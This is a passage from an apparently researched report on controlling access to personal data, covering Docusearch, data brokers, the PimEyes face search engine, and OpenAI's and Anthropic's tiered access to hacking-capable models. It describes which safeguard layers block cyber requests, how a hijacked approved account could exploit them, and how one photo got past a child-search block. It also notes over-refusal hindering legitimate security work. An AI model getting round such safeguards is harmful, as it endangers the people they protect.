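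Youens gave his name, address and telephone number and paid by card. One of the owners, Kenneth Zeiss, phoned him on the day of the first order but could not later remember why. Zeiss phoned again in August, for less than a minute, and no record shows whether they spoke. The court's account does not mention anyone asking Youens why he wanted the information, or Youens giving a reason.

Docusearch obtained the Social Security number from a credit reporting agency and the workplace through a subcontractor, who telephoned Boyer and lied about who she was and why she was calling. The subcontractor didn't know why Youens wanted the information either. The other owner, Daniel Cohn, was a licensed private investigator in Florida, but his licence didn't protect Boyer because it was his customer who had the dangerous purpose.

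Youens paid Docusearch a total of $204, net of the refund. On 15 October he drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and then killed himself.

A purpose check might not have saved Amy Boyer, because Youens could have lied and he already knew where she lived. Harper (2003), in *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules in Amy Boyer privacy case*, argued that the case was really about stalking and murder, and noted that Youens had parked outside her house for hours. The court record partly supports Harper, because Youens gave Docusearch her home address. But Harper was wrong that Youens acquired the other details only in the last days before the killing. Youens might have found her workplace address by following her, but he bought it, and he had it for 37 days before he killed her there.

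In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that investigators and information brokers must take reasonable care when they disclose someone's personal information to a client. The court reasoned that sellers should foresee stalking and identity theft because both are so common, and it cited an estimate that about a million women and 371,000 men were stalked each year in the United States. It considered the duty especially clear when the seller knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

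The court held that a workplace address isn't private if the public can readily observe it, so selling it is not an intrusion on privacy. A broker could still be liable for obtaining the address through a deceptive phone call. AI agents usually find an address by reading web pages and don't need to deceive anyone, so under the ruling, a claim against an agent's provider would probably depend on whether the provider took reasonable care in giving out the address. However, the decision binds only New Hampshire's courts, and the judges answered questions of law without deciding whether Docusearch had in fact been careless.

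### Whether the reforms worked

There is little evidence that any of these responses reduced misuse. Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* says the Boyer ruling led private investigators to regulate themselves more carefully, but it does not measure the effect.

Another breach at ChoicePoint exposed the data of 13,750 people in 2008, two years after its settlement. *FTC settles latest charges against ChoicePoint* (Dissent, 2009) reports the FTC's charge that the company had failed to maintain its court-ordered security programme. That is evidence of poor compliance, but it doesn't show whether the site visits and checks on applicants kept fraudulent customers out.

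The Ngo case is more troubling because Court Ventures accepted someone posing as an investigator a few years after ChoicePoint's penalty had warned the whole industry about customers with false credentials. The detailed requirements in ChoicePoint's settlement applied only to ChoicePoint.

### Regulation since 2024

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule that would have treated data brokers as consumer reporting agencies under the FCRA. People-search sites within its scope would have needed a permissible purpose for each sale. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025), a legal blog, the proposal would also have changed the provisions on permissible purpose.

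The CFPB withdrew its proposed data broker rule in May 2025 (*Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)*). Its acting director called the rule "not necessary or appropriate at this time" (The Hill, *CFPB withdraws proposed rule cracking down on data brokers*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) condemned the decision and warned that data brokers endanger survivors of domestic violence. The legal blog disagreed, describing the proposal as an improper stretch of the FCRA.

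Congress has not passed a general privacy law. In June 2026, a House panel was still arguing over a draft bill, while nearly two dozen states had their own laws, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

California has gone furthest with a different approach, which lets people remove their records from data brokers regardless of why a buyer wants them. After the state verifies that a user lives in California, its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) sends a single deletion request to more than 650 registered brokers. DROP converts the user's contact details into scrambled codes, and each broker converts its own records the same way and looks for matches.

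Brokers began processing requests on 1 August 2026. By the start of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, about 1.4% of the state's population, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. Of these users, 99% had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. CalPrivacy says these results cover the first three months, but brokers had been processing requests for only about two. They have up to 90 days to report what they did, so the figures may rise.

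These results don't show how many users have become hard to find. Some of the 650 brokers never had a record of a given person, and a former partner needs only one broker that still has one. Brokers may also keep information from public records, so the woman's address could remain on sale if it came from a property register. If she moved to another state, she could no longer sign up.

Deletion also treats all users alike. A broker that removes the woman's address withholds it from the process server and her brother too. She may well accept that, since deletion, unlike a purpose check, doesn't require the broker to recognise a lie.

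The system depends on brokers registering. They must do so every year and state whether they have shared data with generative AI developers in the past year. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some have supplied incorrect information, which carries a fine of $200 for each day it stays in the registry. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* include an August 2026 order against LocateSmarter, an Iowa company. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes the allegations that the broker failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

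California has since widened its general right to deletion. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a new law that, from January 2027, ends an exception allowing businesses to keep personal data they obtained from someone other than the consumer.

Outside California, people mostly have to opt out of each broker separately. The Markup's *Following Markup investigation, Congress finds data brokers cost consumers tens of billions* (2026) reports that major brokers promised to make opting out easier after a congressional investigation, which estimated that identity theft from breaches at data brokers had cost consumers $20 billion.

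### Legitimate searchers without a licence

The DPPA's list serves courts, insurers, employers and investigators well. It doesn't mention relatives, journalists or survivors of abuse.

The brother could obtain his sister's motor vehicle record with her written consent, but he would have to find her to get her consent. The Act also allows a state's motor vehicle department to mail her a copy of his request and release her information only if she agrees. This resembles the relay in the illustrative design, but states don't have to offer it, and the letter won't reach her if she hasn't updated her address.

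A journalist might want to find a company's former employee to ask about safety violations. The permitted use for research doesn't cover this, because it bars the researcher from publishing the personal information or using it to contact anyone. The journalist could use a message relay, but a source who fears the company may not want a record of the contact on a provider's servers.

A survivor of abuse has a stronger claim to access if she is seeking a protective order. The DPPA permits uses connected with a court proceeding and doesn't restrict them to lawyers, so she may qualify on her own, as may a tenant who sues her landlord. The illustrative design excluded the tenant because she had no licence, and the DPPA is the better model on this point. A provider could accept a verified court case in place of a licence, though the former partner could then try to qualify by filing a case of his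 own.

A survivor who only wants to know whether her abuser has moved nearby has no legal proceeding to cite. States could help her, because the Act lets them authorise further uses related to public safety. They would still have to decide what proof to ask for, since many survivors have never reported the abuse to the police or a court.

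## What happened when face search engines set their own limits

US companies may sell credit reports or motor vehicle records only for purposes listed in law. PimEyes, a website that uses a photo of a face to find other photos of the same person, had no such list and made its own rules. Two programmers in Poland founded it in 2017. Giorgi Gobronidze, an academic from Georgia, bought it in December 2021 and has defended its rules in several interviews.

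Those rules rely mainly on users' promises, so PimEyes' record is good evidence of what happens when a service takes users at their word, but weak evidence of how well verified access would work.

### From a face to a name

PimEyes crawls the web for photos and converts each face into a numerical code, which represents features such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth. When a user uploads a photo, PimEyes converts that face the same way, looks for similar codes, and returns the matching photos and the pages they came from. This account comes from *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, a 2022 interview with Gobronidze by netzpolitik.org, a German digital rights news site.

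PimEyes doesn't supply names. "We don't identify people," Gobronidze told the US broadcaster NPR (Allyn, 2023, *'Too dangerous'*). But the page where a photo appears often includes the person's name. If a hospital's website shows the woman in the example with her colleagues, her former partner can learn where she works by opening the page.

For *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, Laufer and Meineck tested PimEyes in 2020 on 94 members of the German parliament. They took screenshots from parliamentary television, many showing faces at an angle, and shrank the faces to the size of stamps. PimEyes found other photos of the same person in 93 cases. The searches took less than five minutes in total and returned more than 2,500 links.

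In The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022), PimEyes found photos of all twelve journalists who volunteered, even when the uploaded picture showed them in sunglasses or a mask, and most of the matches were correct.

Politicians and journalists are easy targets because many photos of them are online. A search for a Frankfurt banker whom Laufer and Meineck call Dylan returned only two results, but they included a photo of him at an LGBT party eight years earlier. He had forgotten the photo, and anyone could find it by uploading his picture from a professional networking site.

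A large index also contains many lookalikes. If it holds N faces and the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, then:

Expected false matches per search = N × f

PimEyes claimed nearly three billion faces in 2023. At a false match rate of one in a million, which Cooper and Farid used for their senators, a single search would return about 3,000 strangers. A face search engine has to set a far stricter rate or show only the closest matches, and its results will still include some strangers. When the New York Times searched for its female journalists, the false matches often came from pornography sites.

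### The promise to search only for oneself

PimEyes at first had no rule against searching for other people. In June 2020 its homepage suggested looking up famous people and showed photos of Oprah Winfrey and the Duchess of Sussex. Its founders also ran a site called Catfished, which urged users to "find out more about your crush". Soon after Laufer and Meineck sent the company questions about stalking, the homepage told visitors to protect their own privacy, and users had to tick a box to confirm that the face they uploaded was theirs.

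Two years later, the box was still the main safeguard. Gobronidze told the New York Times that he relied on people to act "ethically". When netzpolitik.org asked how PimEyes would know whether a user had permission to search for three friends, he answered, "We don't know this and we don't check it."

The company's products also make little sense for people who search only for themselves. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, its homepage, offered these plans in August 2026:

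| Plan | Searches a day | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Plus | 75 | 10 |
| PROtect | 125 | 20 |
| Advanced | Unlimited | 500 |

An alert notifies the customer when a new photo of a chosen face appears online. In 2020, paying customers could set 25 alerts, which the company explained by saying that several photos of one person improve accuracy. Laufer and Meineck found that a single alert already accepted several photos, so someone watching for her own face would need only one. Alerts may be more dangerous than searches. If a woman's new employer posts a photo of her, a former partner who has set an alert for her face could be notified without searching again.

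Gobronidze has never treated the rule as absolute. He told the New York Times that he approved of investigative journalists using PimEyes and of its use to identify people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021. The homepage now advertises to lawyers, private investigators and security teams. Yet under the company's terms in September 2025, "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited", according to a letter to Gobronidze from Blackburn (2025), a US senator who chairs a subcommittee on privacy. A private investigator who responded to the advertising could break those terms by searching for someone else.

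Some customers check the purpose of searches themselves. The New York Times lets its journalists use face search for reporting, but a senior editor and the legal department must approve each request. A newspaper can do this because it knows its staff and their assignments, while PimEyes doesn't know who its users are or why they are searching.

### How PimEyes could have enforced its own rule

Checking a user's identity usually doesn't show why they are looking for someone. But it can enforce a rule that people search only for themselves, because the service only needs to know whether the user and the target are the same person. In Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*, John Gunn, the head of the identification company Token, proposed that PimEyes check each user's photo ID and then use its own face matching to block searches for any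 other face. The former partner could pass that check under his real name, but he could search only for himself.

Gunn's company sells biometric identification, and he did not test the idea. It would also exclude people with good reasons to search for someone else, such as the husband who, according to Gobronidze, used PimEyes to take down photos of his wife that had leaked from his laptop.

Gobronidze said PimEyes had discussed verifying users but decided against it because they would have to submit much more than a photograph, which would turn the company into "a data accumulating monster". The worry is reasonable. Arntz (2026) reports in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that a researcher found an exposed database of pictures belonging to ClarityCheck, a people-finding service.

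But a service could enforce this rule without identity documents by refusing uploads, taking a live picture of the user and searching only for that face. It would also need a good liveness test. An anonymous reader commented under Laufer and Meineck's article that PimEyes for a time accepted only webcam pictures from people who didn't pay. Today the PimEyes homepage accepts an uploaded photo from anyone.

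Köver (2026) reports in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* that, as of October 2026, a PimEyes user uploads a photo, ticks a few boxes to accept the terms, and gets results within seconds. After six years of criticism, PimEyes still does not verify who is searching.

### Payment as a deterrent

Gobronidze's main answer to stalking is that PimEyes charges money. In 2020 anyone could search for free without registering, though only subscribers saw the links. He told netzpolitik.org that the company had since put its results behind a paywall and lost customers as a result. Paying users leave billing details, which PimEyes would give to the police if someone used the account to commit a crime.

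This may deter some people, but it doesn't establish why a customer is searching. The price is also low, at €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to Köver. Liam Youens was willing to pay Docusearch far more than that, by card and in his own name.

Gobronidze also claimed that stalkers don't use the Advanced plan, which then cost about €370 a month, because nobody would pay that much for public information. In the same interview he said that the plan had about 150 users and that PimEyes had recently banned 25 for suspicious activity, or roughly one account in seven. Some of the 25 may only have shared a login, but that many bans is hard to reconcile with his claim.

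### Account bans

In September 2022 the privacy group Big Brother Watch complained about PimEyes to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The group's solicitor said that PimEyes carried out no checks and let anyone search for anyone else's face. In the BBC's *Stalking fears over PimEyes facial search engine*, Gobronidze replied that a "data security unit" looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a man who only ever searches for women. Both statements can be true, because the unit looks for patterns, while PimEyes doesn't check a user's claim before a search.

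In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, Gobronidze listed the signs his staff look for. One is volume, since an ordinary person can't make 1,200 searches in a day. Another is the variety of people searched for. A man who uploads pictures of ten different women in one day is probably stalking them. Staff also checked images for children every week, and sometimes asked the customer for an explanation.

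These checks would miss the former partner, who uploads one woman's photo, perhaps once, because a woman searching for herself would do the same. PimEyes could tell them apart only by comparing the uploaded face with the customer's, and it has no picture of the customer. Even a man who searches for a different woman every day would stay far below the volume threshold.

Gobronidze told NPR that PimEyes had intercepted a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searches for children, and that critics exaggerate the problem. In 2023 he reported 118,000 searches a day, a rate of about 43 million a year. A few hundred interceptions could mean that misuse is rare or that the company seldom notices it, and nobody outside PimEyes has the data to tell which.

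He also told netzpolitik.org that there were "zero cases" of crimes committed through PimEyes, and that the company would give the police any information they demanded. At most, that count would cover the cases the police had raised with PimEyes. It could miss others, because a woman whose former partner appears at her workplace, for example, may never learn how he found it.

Some harmful uses have become public. One person told the New York Times that he searched for explicit photos of his Facebook friends. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database describes a photo collage of a middle-school teacher, which showed her driving licence, her address and the outside of her home. The reporter could not establish whether PimEyes had found all the photos. Blackburn wrote to Gobronidze because activists had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 officers of the US immigration service ICE.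 She asked how he enforced his ban on searching for other people.

PimEyes's privacy promises weaken its monitoring. In 2020 the founders said they kept uploaded photos for 48 hours. The 2026 homepage says PimEyes never stores uploads and discards each search once the user has the results. If so, PimEyes could still tell the police who paid for an account, but perhaps not whose face the customer had looked up.

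### Blocks on children, places and social media

PimEyes has also built some restrictions into its software. These don't depend on a promise, so outsiders can test them more directly.

When Big Brother Watch complained in 2022, people could search PimEyes for a face of any age. In October 2023 PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces, using software that estimates age from the photo. The company had already banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children. Gobronidze said he had planned the block since buying the company, but PimEyes fully deployed it only after the New York Times published an article on AI-based threats to children.

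The newspaper then tested it with a photo of Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen as child stars, according to Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. PimEyes refused to search for the twin facing the camera. It accepted the other, who was in profile, and returned dozens of pictures of her as a child. Gobronidze said the software worked well for children under 14 but had "accuracy issues" with teenagers.

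One photo can't show how often the block fails, but it does show that someone with no skill can get around it by trying another picture. The block also turned away parents, some of whom had used PimEyes to find photos of their children that they hadn't known were online. PimEyes made an exception for human rights organisations that work on children's rights.

PimEyes says it restricts access by location too. By 2023 it had blocked 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, over fears that governments would use its search engine against dissidents. It also said it offered no services in Illinois, where a state law lets people sue companies that mishandle their biometric data. The Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert* (2024) describes a test in late April 2023, weeks after PimEyes updated its privacy policy to claim it had taken every possible technical measure to block data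 linked to Illinois. Prosecutors opened the site on a computer and a phone in the state, searched for four residents, and found photos of all four, including one private citizen.

PimEyes may have changed most in its use of social media photos. In 2020 the company denied collecting photos from social networks, but Laufer and Meineck found results from Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter. Facebook, which owned Instagram, banned the accounts linked to PimEyes and sent a legal demand. In the New York Times test two years later, the photos came from news articles, wedding photographers, review sites, blogs and pornography sites. The platforms' legal threats may explain the change, though neither report establishes that.

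### The opt-out that requires identification

People can ask PimEyes to stop showing their photos. Cher Scarlett, a computer engineer, tried this in 2022 after a search for her own face turned up explicit photos from an abusive audition when she was 19. She hadn't known the photos were online.

PimEyes first offered to exclude the photos if she bought a plan costing $89.99 to $299.99 a month. She called this "essentially extortion" but eventually bought the most expensive plan. Gobronidze pointed to a free removal tool, which the site did not display prominently, and showed that PimEyes had refunded her.

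Scarlett also used the free opt-out, submitting a photo of herself as a teenager and a scan of her government ID. In April PimEyes confirmed it had removed her results. A month later the New York Times searched for her face, with her permission, and got more than 100 results, including the explicit photos.

Gobronidze explained that an opt-out removes only photos that closely resemble the submitted one and are in the index at the time, so people have to repeat it regularly, with several photos. A looser match would remove more photos of Scarlett but also some of strangers who look like her. PimEyes could search for her again after each update of its index, but it would then have to keep her facial code permanently, which someone trying to leave a face database may not want.

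Other removals had failed before Gobronidze took over. In 2020 Dylan and one of the netzpolitik.org journalists each asked PimEyes to remove a photo. Both received a confirmation, but the photos stayed in the results. The company told the journalists that the function was "working properly".

PimEyes also gave conflicting directions about the ID it required. The Cook County prosecutors found that PimEyes told people in its instructions to leave their name visible on the ID, but told them in its privacy policy to cover everything except their face. The prosecutors advised people to hide the name.

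Blackburn asked why PimEyes demands identification from people who want to opt out but not from people who want to search. Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar at Cornell University, had made much the same objection in 2022 and called the tick-box "absurd". PimEyes applied its strictest check to the less dangerous request. An impostor who opts somebody out removes that person's photos from the results, which rarely hurts them, whereas a stalker who is allowed to search may find his victim.

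### Clearview's restriction to government customers

Clearview AI has a larger index than PimEyes and a much narrower group of users. Laufer and Meineck recount that it once sold to companies as well as governments and police forces. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under the Illinois biometric law and agreed not to give most private companies and individuals in the US access to its face database.

This is a stronger control than a tick-box because Clearview can verify that a customer is a police force. The former partner can't open an account, whatever he promises. Unlike PimEyes' rules, the restriction resulted from a lawsuit. It also still lets police officers search, some of whom have looked people up for private reasons, and it doesn't protect people like Robert Dillon from a false match.

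Like Microsoft's Face API, Clearview also shuts out the woman's brother and the process server.

### Companies that held face search back

Google and Meta both developed powerful face search tools but did not release them to the public, the journalist Kashmir Hill told Allyn. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, said face search was the only technology Google had built and decided to withhold, because someone such as a dictator could misuse it.

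A limit that a company sets for itself protects people only until the company drops it. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints, the codes that represent faces, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing NameTag, a smart glasses feature that would identify people in view and give the wearer information about them through Meta's AI assistant. An internal memo suggested launching it during a period of political turmoil, when privacy groups would be busy with other issues, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*.

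In June WIRED found substantial parts of NameTag in the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had never switched the feature on. The code would have converted faces into faceprints, compared them with a collection on the wearer's phone, and cropped and stored the faces it didn't recognise. Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's article appeared and called the feature exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

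A collection on the wearer's own phone would be much safer than an index of the web if it contained only people who had agreed to be in it, but WIRED's finding that the code kept unrecognised faces for later processing makes that condition doubtful. Glasses can also be dangerous without built-in recognition, because their camera can supply the photo while a website does the search. Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had shown how people could use Meta's glasses to expose strangers' personal details.

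### Smaller face search services

PimEyes tells users to search only for themselves, but FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* invites them to "Find People Online by Photo" and promotes the service as a way to expose romance scammers and criminals. Users tick a box to accept its terms. A self-only rule would forbid some legitimate searches, such as checking whether a date is using someone else's photos, but a stalker can upload his victim's photo to the same page.

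FaceSearch's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit stalking and harassment and make users responsible for what they submit. They also limit free searches to one allowance per network, which a user can't renew by clearing cookies or opening a second account. FaceSearch thus enforces its limit on free searches by technical means, while its ban on stalking depends on somebody noticing the stalking.

*How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (Silverman, 2025) surveyed nine services for Indicator, a publication for online investigators. Three of them, including PimEyes, answered the questionnaire, and a fourth replied by email. Some would not disclose who owned them, and one was based in Iran. There is little reason to trust a provider's promise to monitor its users if nobody knows who owns the provider. Anyone PimEyes bans can also switch to one of the other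 services.

### Enforcement in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to biometric data that identifies a person. In 2020 Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, said PimEyes would need the express consent of everyone in its database. PimEyes said at the time that the database held 900 million faces.

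PimEyes has answered this objection in different ways. Its founders said they identified nobody because they attached no names to faces. Gobronidze later compared the index, which lists web addresses and the facial features found there, to a library's card catalogue. By 2025 the company said it held no biometric data, only "photographic indexes" of characteristics such as shapes, colours and contrast, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes new tool will be able to search billions of faces*. The last explanation is hard to believe, because the homepage advertises facial recognition and a system that compared colour and contrast would struggle to recognise a reporter in a photo taken ten years earlier.

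Regulators have had trouble reaching PimEyes. Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained about the company to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority closed the case in November 2025. According to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*, the authority considered the company's conduct unlawful but sent only an "information letter", because PimEyes appeared to be in Dubai and didn't respond. During the proceedings, PimEyes had also given its location as Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

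Marx sued the authority with support from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, on 30 April 2026 (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). The group argues that Hamburg could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or take measures against Gobronidze personally. None of these would need the company's cooperation.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, and Clearview appealed. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK data protection law can apply to Clearview's processing because it relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023, since updated). The tribunal sent the case back to a lower one to decide the rest of the appeal.

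The EU's AI Act contains a ban that fits PimEyes more closely. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. Köver reports that Germany did not name an enforcement authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, until summer 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can investigate without a complaint, but would not tell her whether it was doing so.

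The German government wants to let the police compare suspects' faces with photos on the open web. Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition* reports that civil society groups fear this could lead to contracts with Clearview or PimEyes.

The AI Act's ban concerns how a company builds its index, regardless of who uses it. If the ban covers an index that PimEyes scraped from the web, verifying every customer and approving every purpose would not make that index legal in the EU. A provider offering verified face search there would need another source of faces, such as people who agreed to be included. With an index of consenting people, the brother could find his sister only if she had enrolled.

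## How AI companies run tiered access to hacking capabilities

Unlike PimEyes, which trusts what its users say, OpenAI and Anthropic check the people who want their models' help with hacking. They have changed those checks several times since the start of 2026.

Cybersecurity was a natural place to start because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. A researcher who wants to repair a program looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that an outsider could abuse. To prove that the flaw is serious, she may have to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. A criminal needs the same flaw and exploit. When OpenAI launched its programme, it acknowledged that earlier restrictions had made honest security work harder. It also expected other companies, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar capabilities soon, so it wanted defenders to have them first.

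### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began on 5 February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, partly to remedy false alarms. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and users who lost access to the model could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI's developer page *Cyber Safety* stated that the company wanted "very few users" to need to join.

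By April, OpenAI wanted thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in its trusted access program. It announced further tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The model refused fewer security requests and could analyse a compiled program without its source code. The first organisations to sign up included Bank of America, Cisco and NVIDIA, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI also gave the model to US and UK government institutes for testing.

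In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a model that even Red customers need separate approval to use. OpenAI's current help page for Daybreak sets out these levels:

| Level | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Secure code review, threat modelling, patching | Many requests that could also serve an attack |
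| Blue | Approved adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, for work such as malware analysis | The specialised cyber models; newer general models keep their standard safeguards |
| Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newer general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for authorised attacks and advanced research | GPT-6 Cyber; requests that look abusive or too ambiguous |
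| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with separate approval for this model | OpenAI's specialised model for finding and exploiting flaws | Requests that look abusive or too ambiguous |

The one exception to the rules for Blue is that staff with Blue access also get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra if their employer has approval for Red. At every level, customers may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

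### Why permission alone did not unlock much

OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
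| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection, the filters outside the model. GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly everything because of its training, the second layer. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past that layer.

A people-finding service would have the same problem. OpenAI has trained its models to refuse requests for private home addresses, so a process server with the right permission might still get a refusal. The provider would have to train a model that takes the user's permission into account, or a separate one for approved users.

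The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive work, which Blue is meant to support. It also measures only how readily a model helps. GPT-5.6-Cyber would presumably help a criminal who had taken over an approved account just as readily.

### How a researcher gets approval

OpenAI's troubleshooting page describes what a researcher has to do if she wants to look for flaws in a free program she maintains in her spare time.

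She needs a paid plan and an account setting called Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, and OpenAI checks the key's model using signed information from the key. A passkey on her phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements, a month longer than OpenAI had first announced.

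She can then start the identity check, which the verification company Persona runs. The check covers her government ID and other signals, such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. She must be at least 18. OpenAI also weighs her intended use and the risk before it decides.

If OpenAI approves her, she gets Blue. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the Daybreak switch is off by default, and the standard safeguards apply to her requests until she turns it on. She can't apply for Red, however good her reputation, because OpenAI takes applications only from businesses. It says a few individuals may have access as exceptions.

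If she later removes her only security key, she can lose her approval and have to verify her identity again. If OpenAI rejects her, its support staff can't overrule the decision or tell her what the checks found.

### How a company gets approval

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies, such as a hospital software maker that wants its security team to attack its own product before criminals do.

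The owner of a company's OpenAI workspace applies for Blue and asks an account representative about Red. Persona may email the company's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Each approval specifies which users, models and products it covers.

After approval, Red stays off until the owner switches it on. The owner can give access only to the testers. Programs that connect directly to OpenAI's models must use a named project reserved for the company's internal work. The company must also require single sign-on, a central login that it controls, wherever it uses Red.

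GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. By default, programs can reach it only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen access key isn't enough on its own to use the model.

A company with access can't resell it, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for customers. Security firms that serve clients can join a partner programme instead. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner's clients don't get access to the model themselves.

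### The verification fault of August 2026

On 19 August, researchers who had already passed the check found that their Blue access was gone. Replying in a thread on its forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI said that a technical issue had caused a limited set of users to lose access and told them to verify their identity again.

Several users in the thread said the second check rejected them, and two said they could not try again after three failures. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one researcher describes losing access after having it for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical fault had removed it and advised the researcher to reapply. When the new application failed, the staff said they could not restore the old result or change the new one.

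OpenAI has since said that it was at fault, corrected a problem in its verification process, and removed access from the affected accounts. That wording suggests the process may have let in people it should have stopped, but OpenAI hasn't said so, or said how many accounts lost access. The number can't be estimated from the forum posts, because users who easily regained access had little reason to post.

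A similar fault in a people-finding service could do more harm. Wrongly removing the process server would delay a court case, but the former partner could get the address if he were wrongly approved for even a day.

### Anthropic's move from a partner list to applications

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it warned that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that only about 40 organisations were getting access. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

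Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, puts the intended size of this programme, Project Glasswing, at around 200 organisations. It also reports that in June Anthropic suddenly suspended the partners' access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic now takes applications for access to hacking capabilities. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, describes three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier.

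| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised tests | 25 | None |

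Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. A testing firm that wants Red Team access can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or similar document.

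Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The fake businesses that fooled ChoicePoint would have found it harder to pass under these rules.

An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the Specialized tier. In an earlier version of its rules, from October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

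Some requests stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, and anything with a stated malicious purpose. In a September letter to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) said ransomware development was also off limits. It also offered a form for reporting lawful work that the safeguards had blocked by mistake.

### A short list or broad verified access

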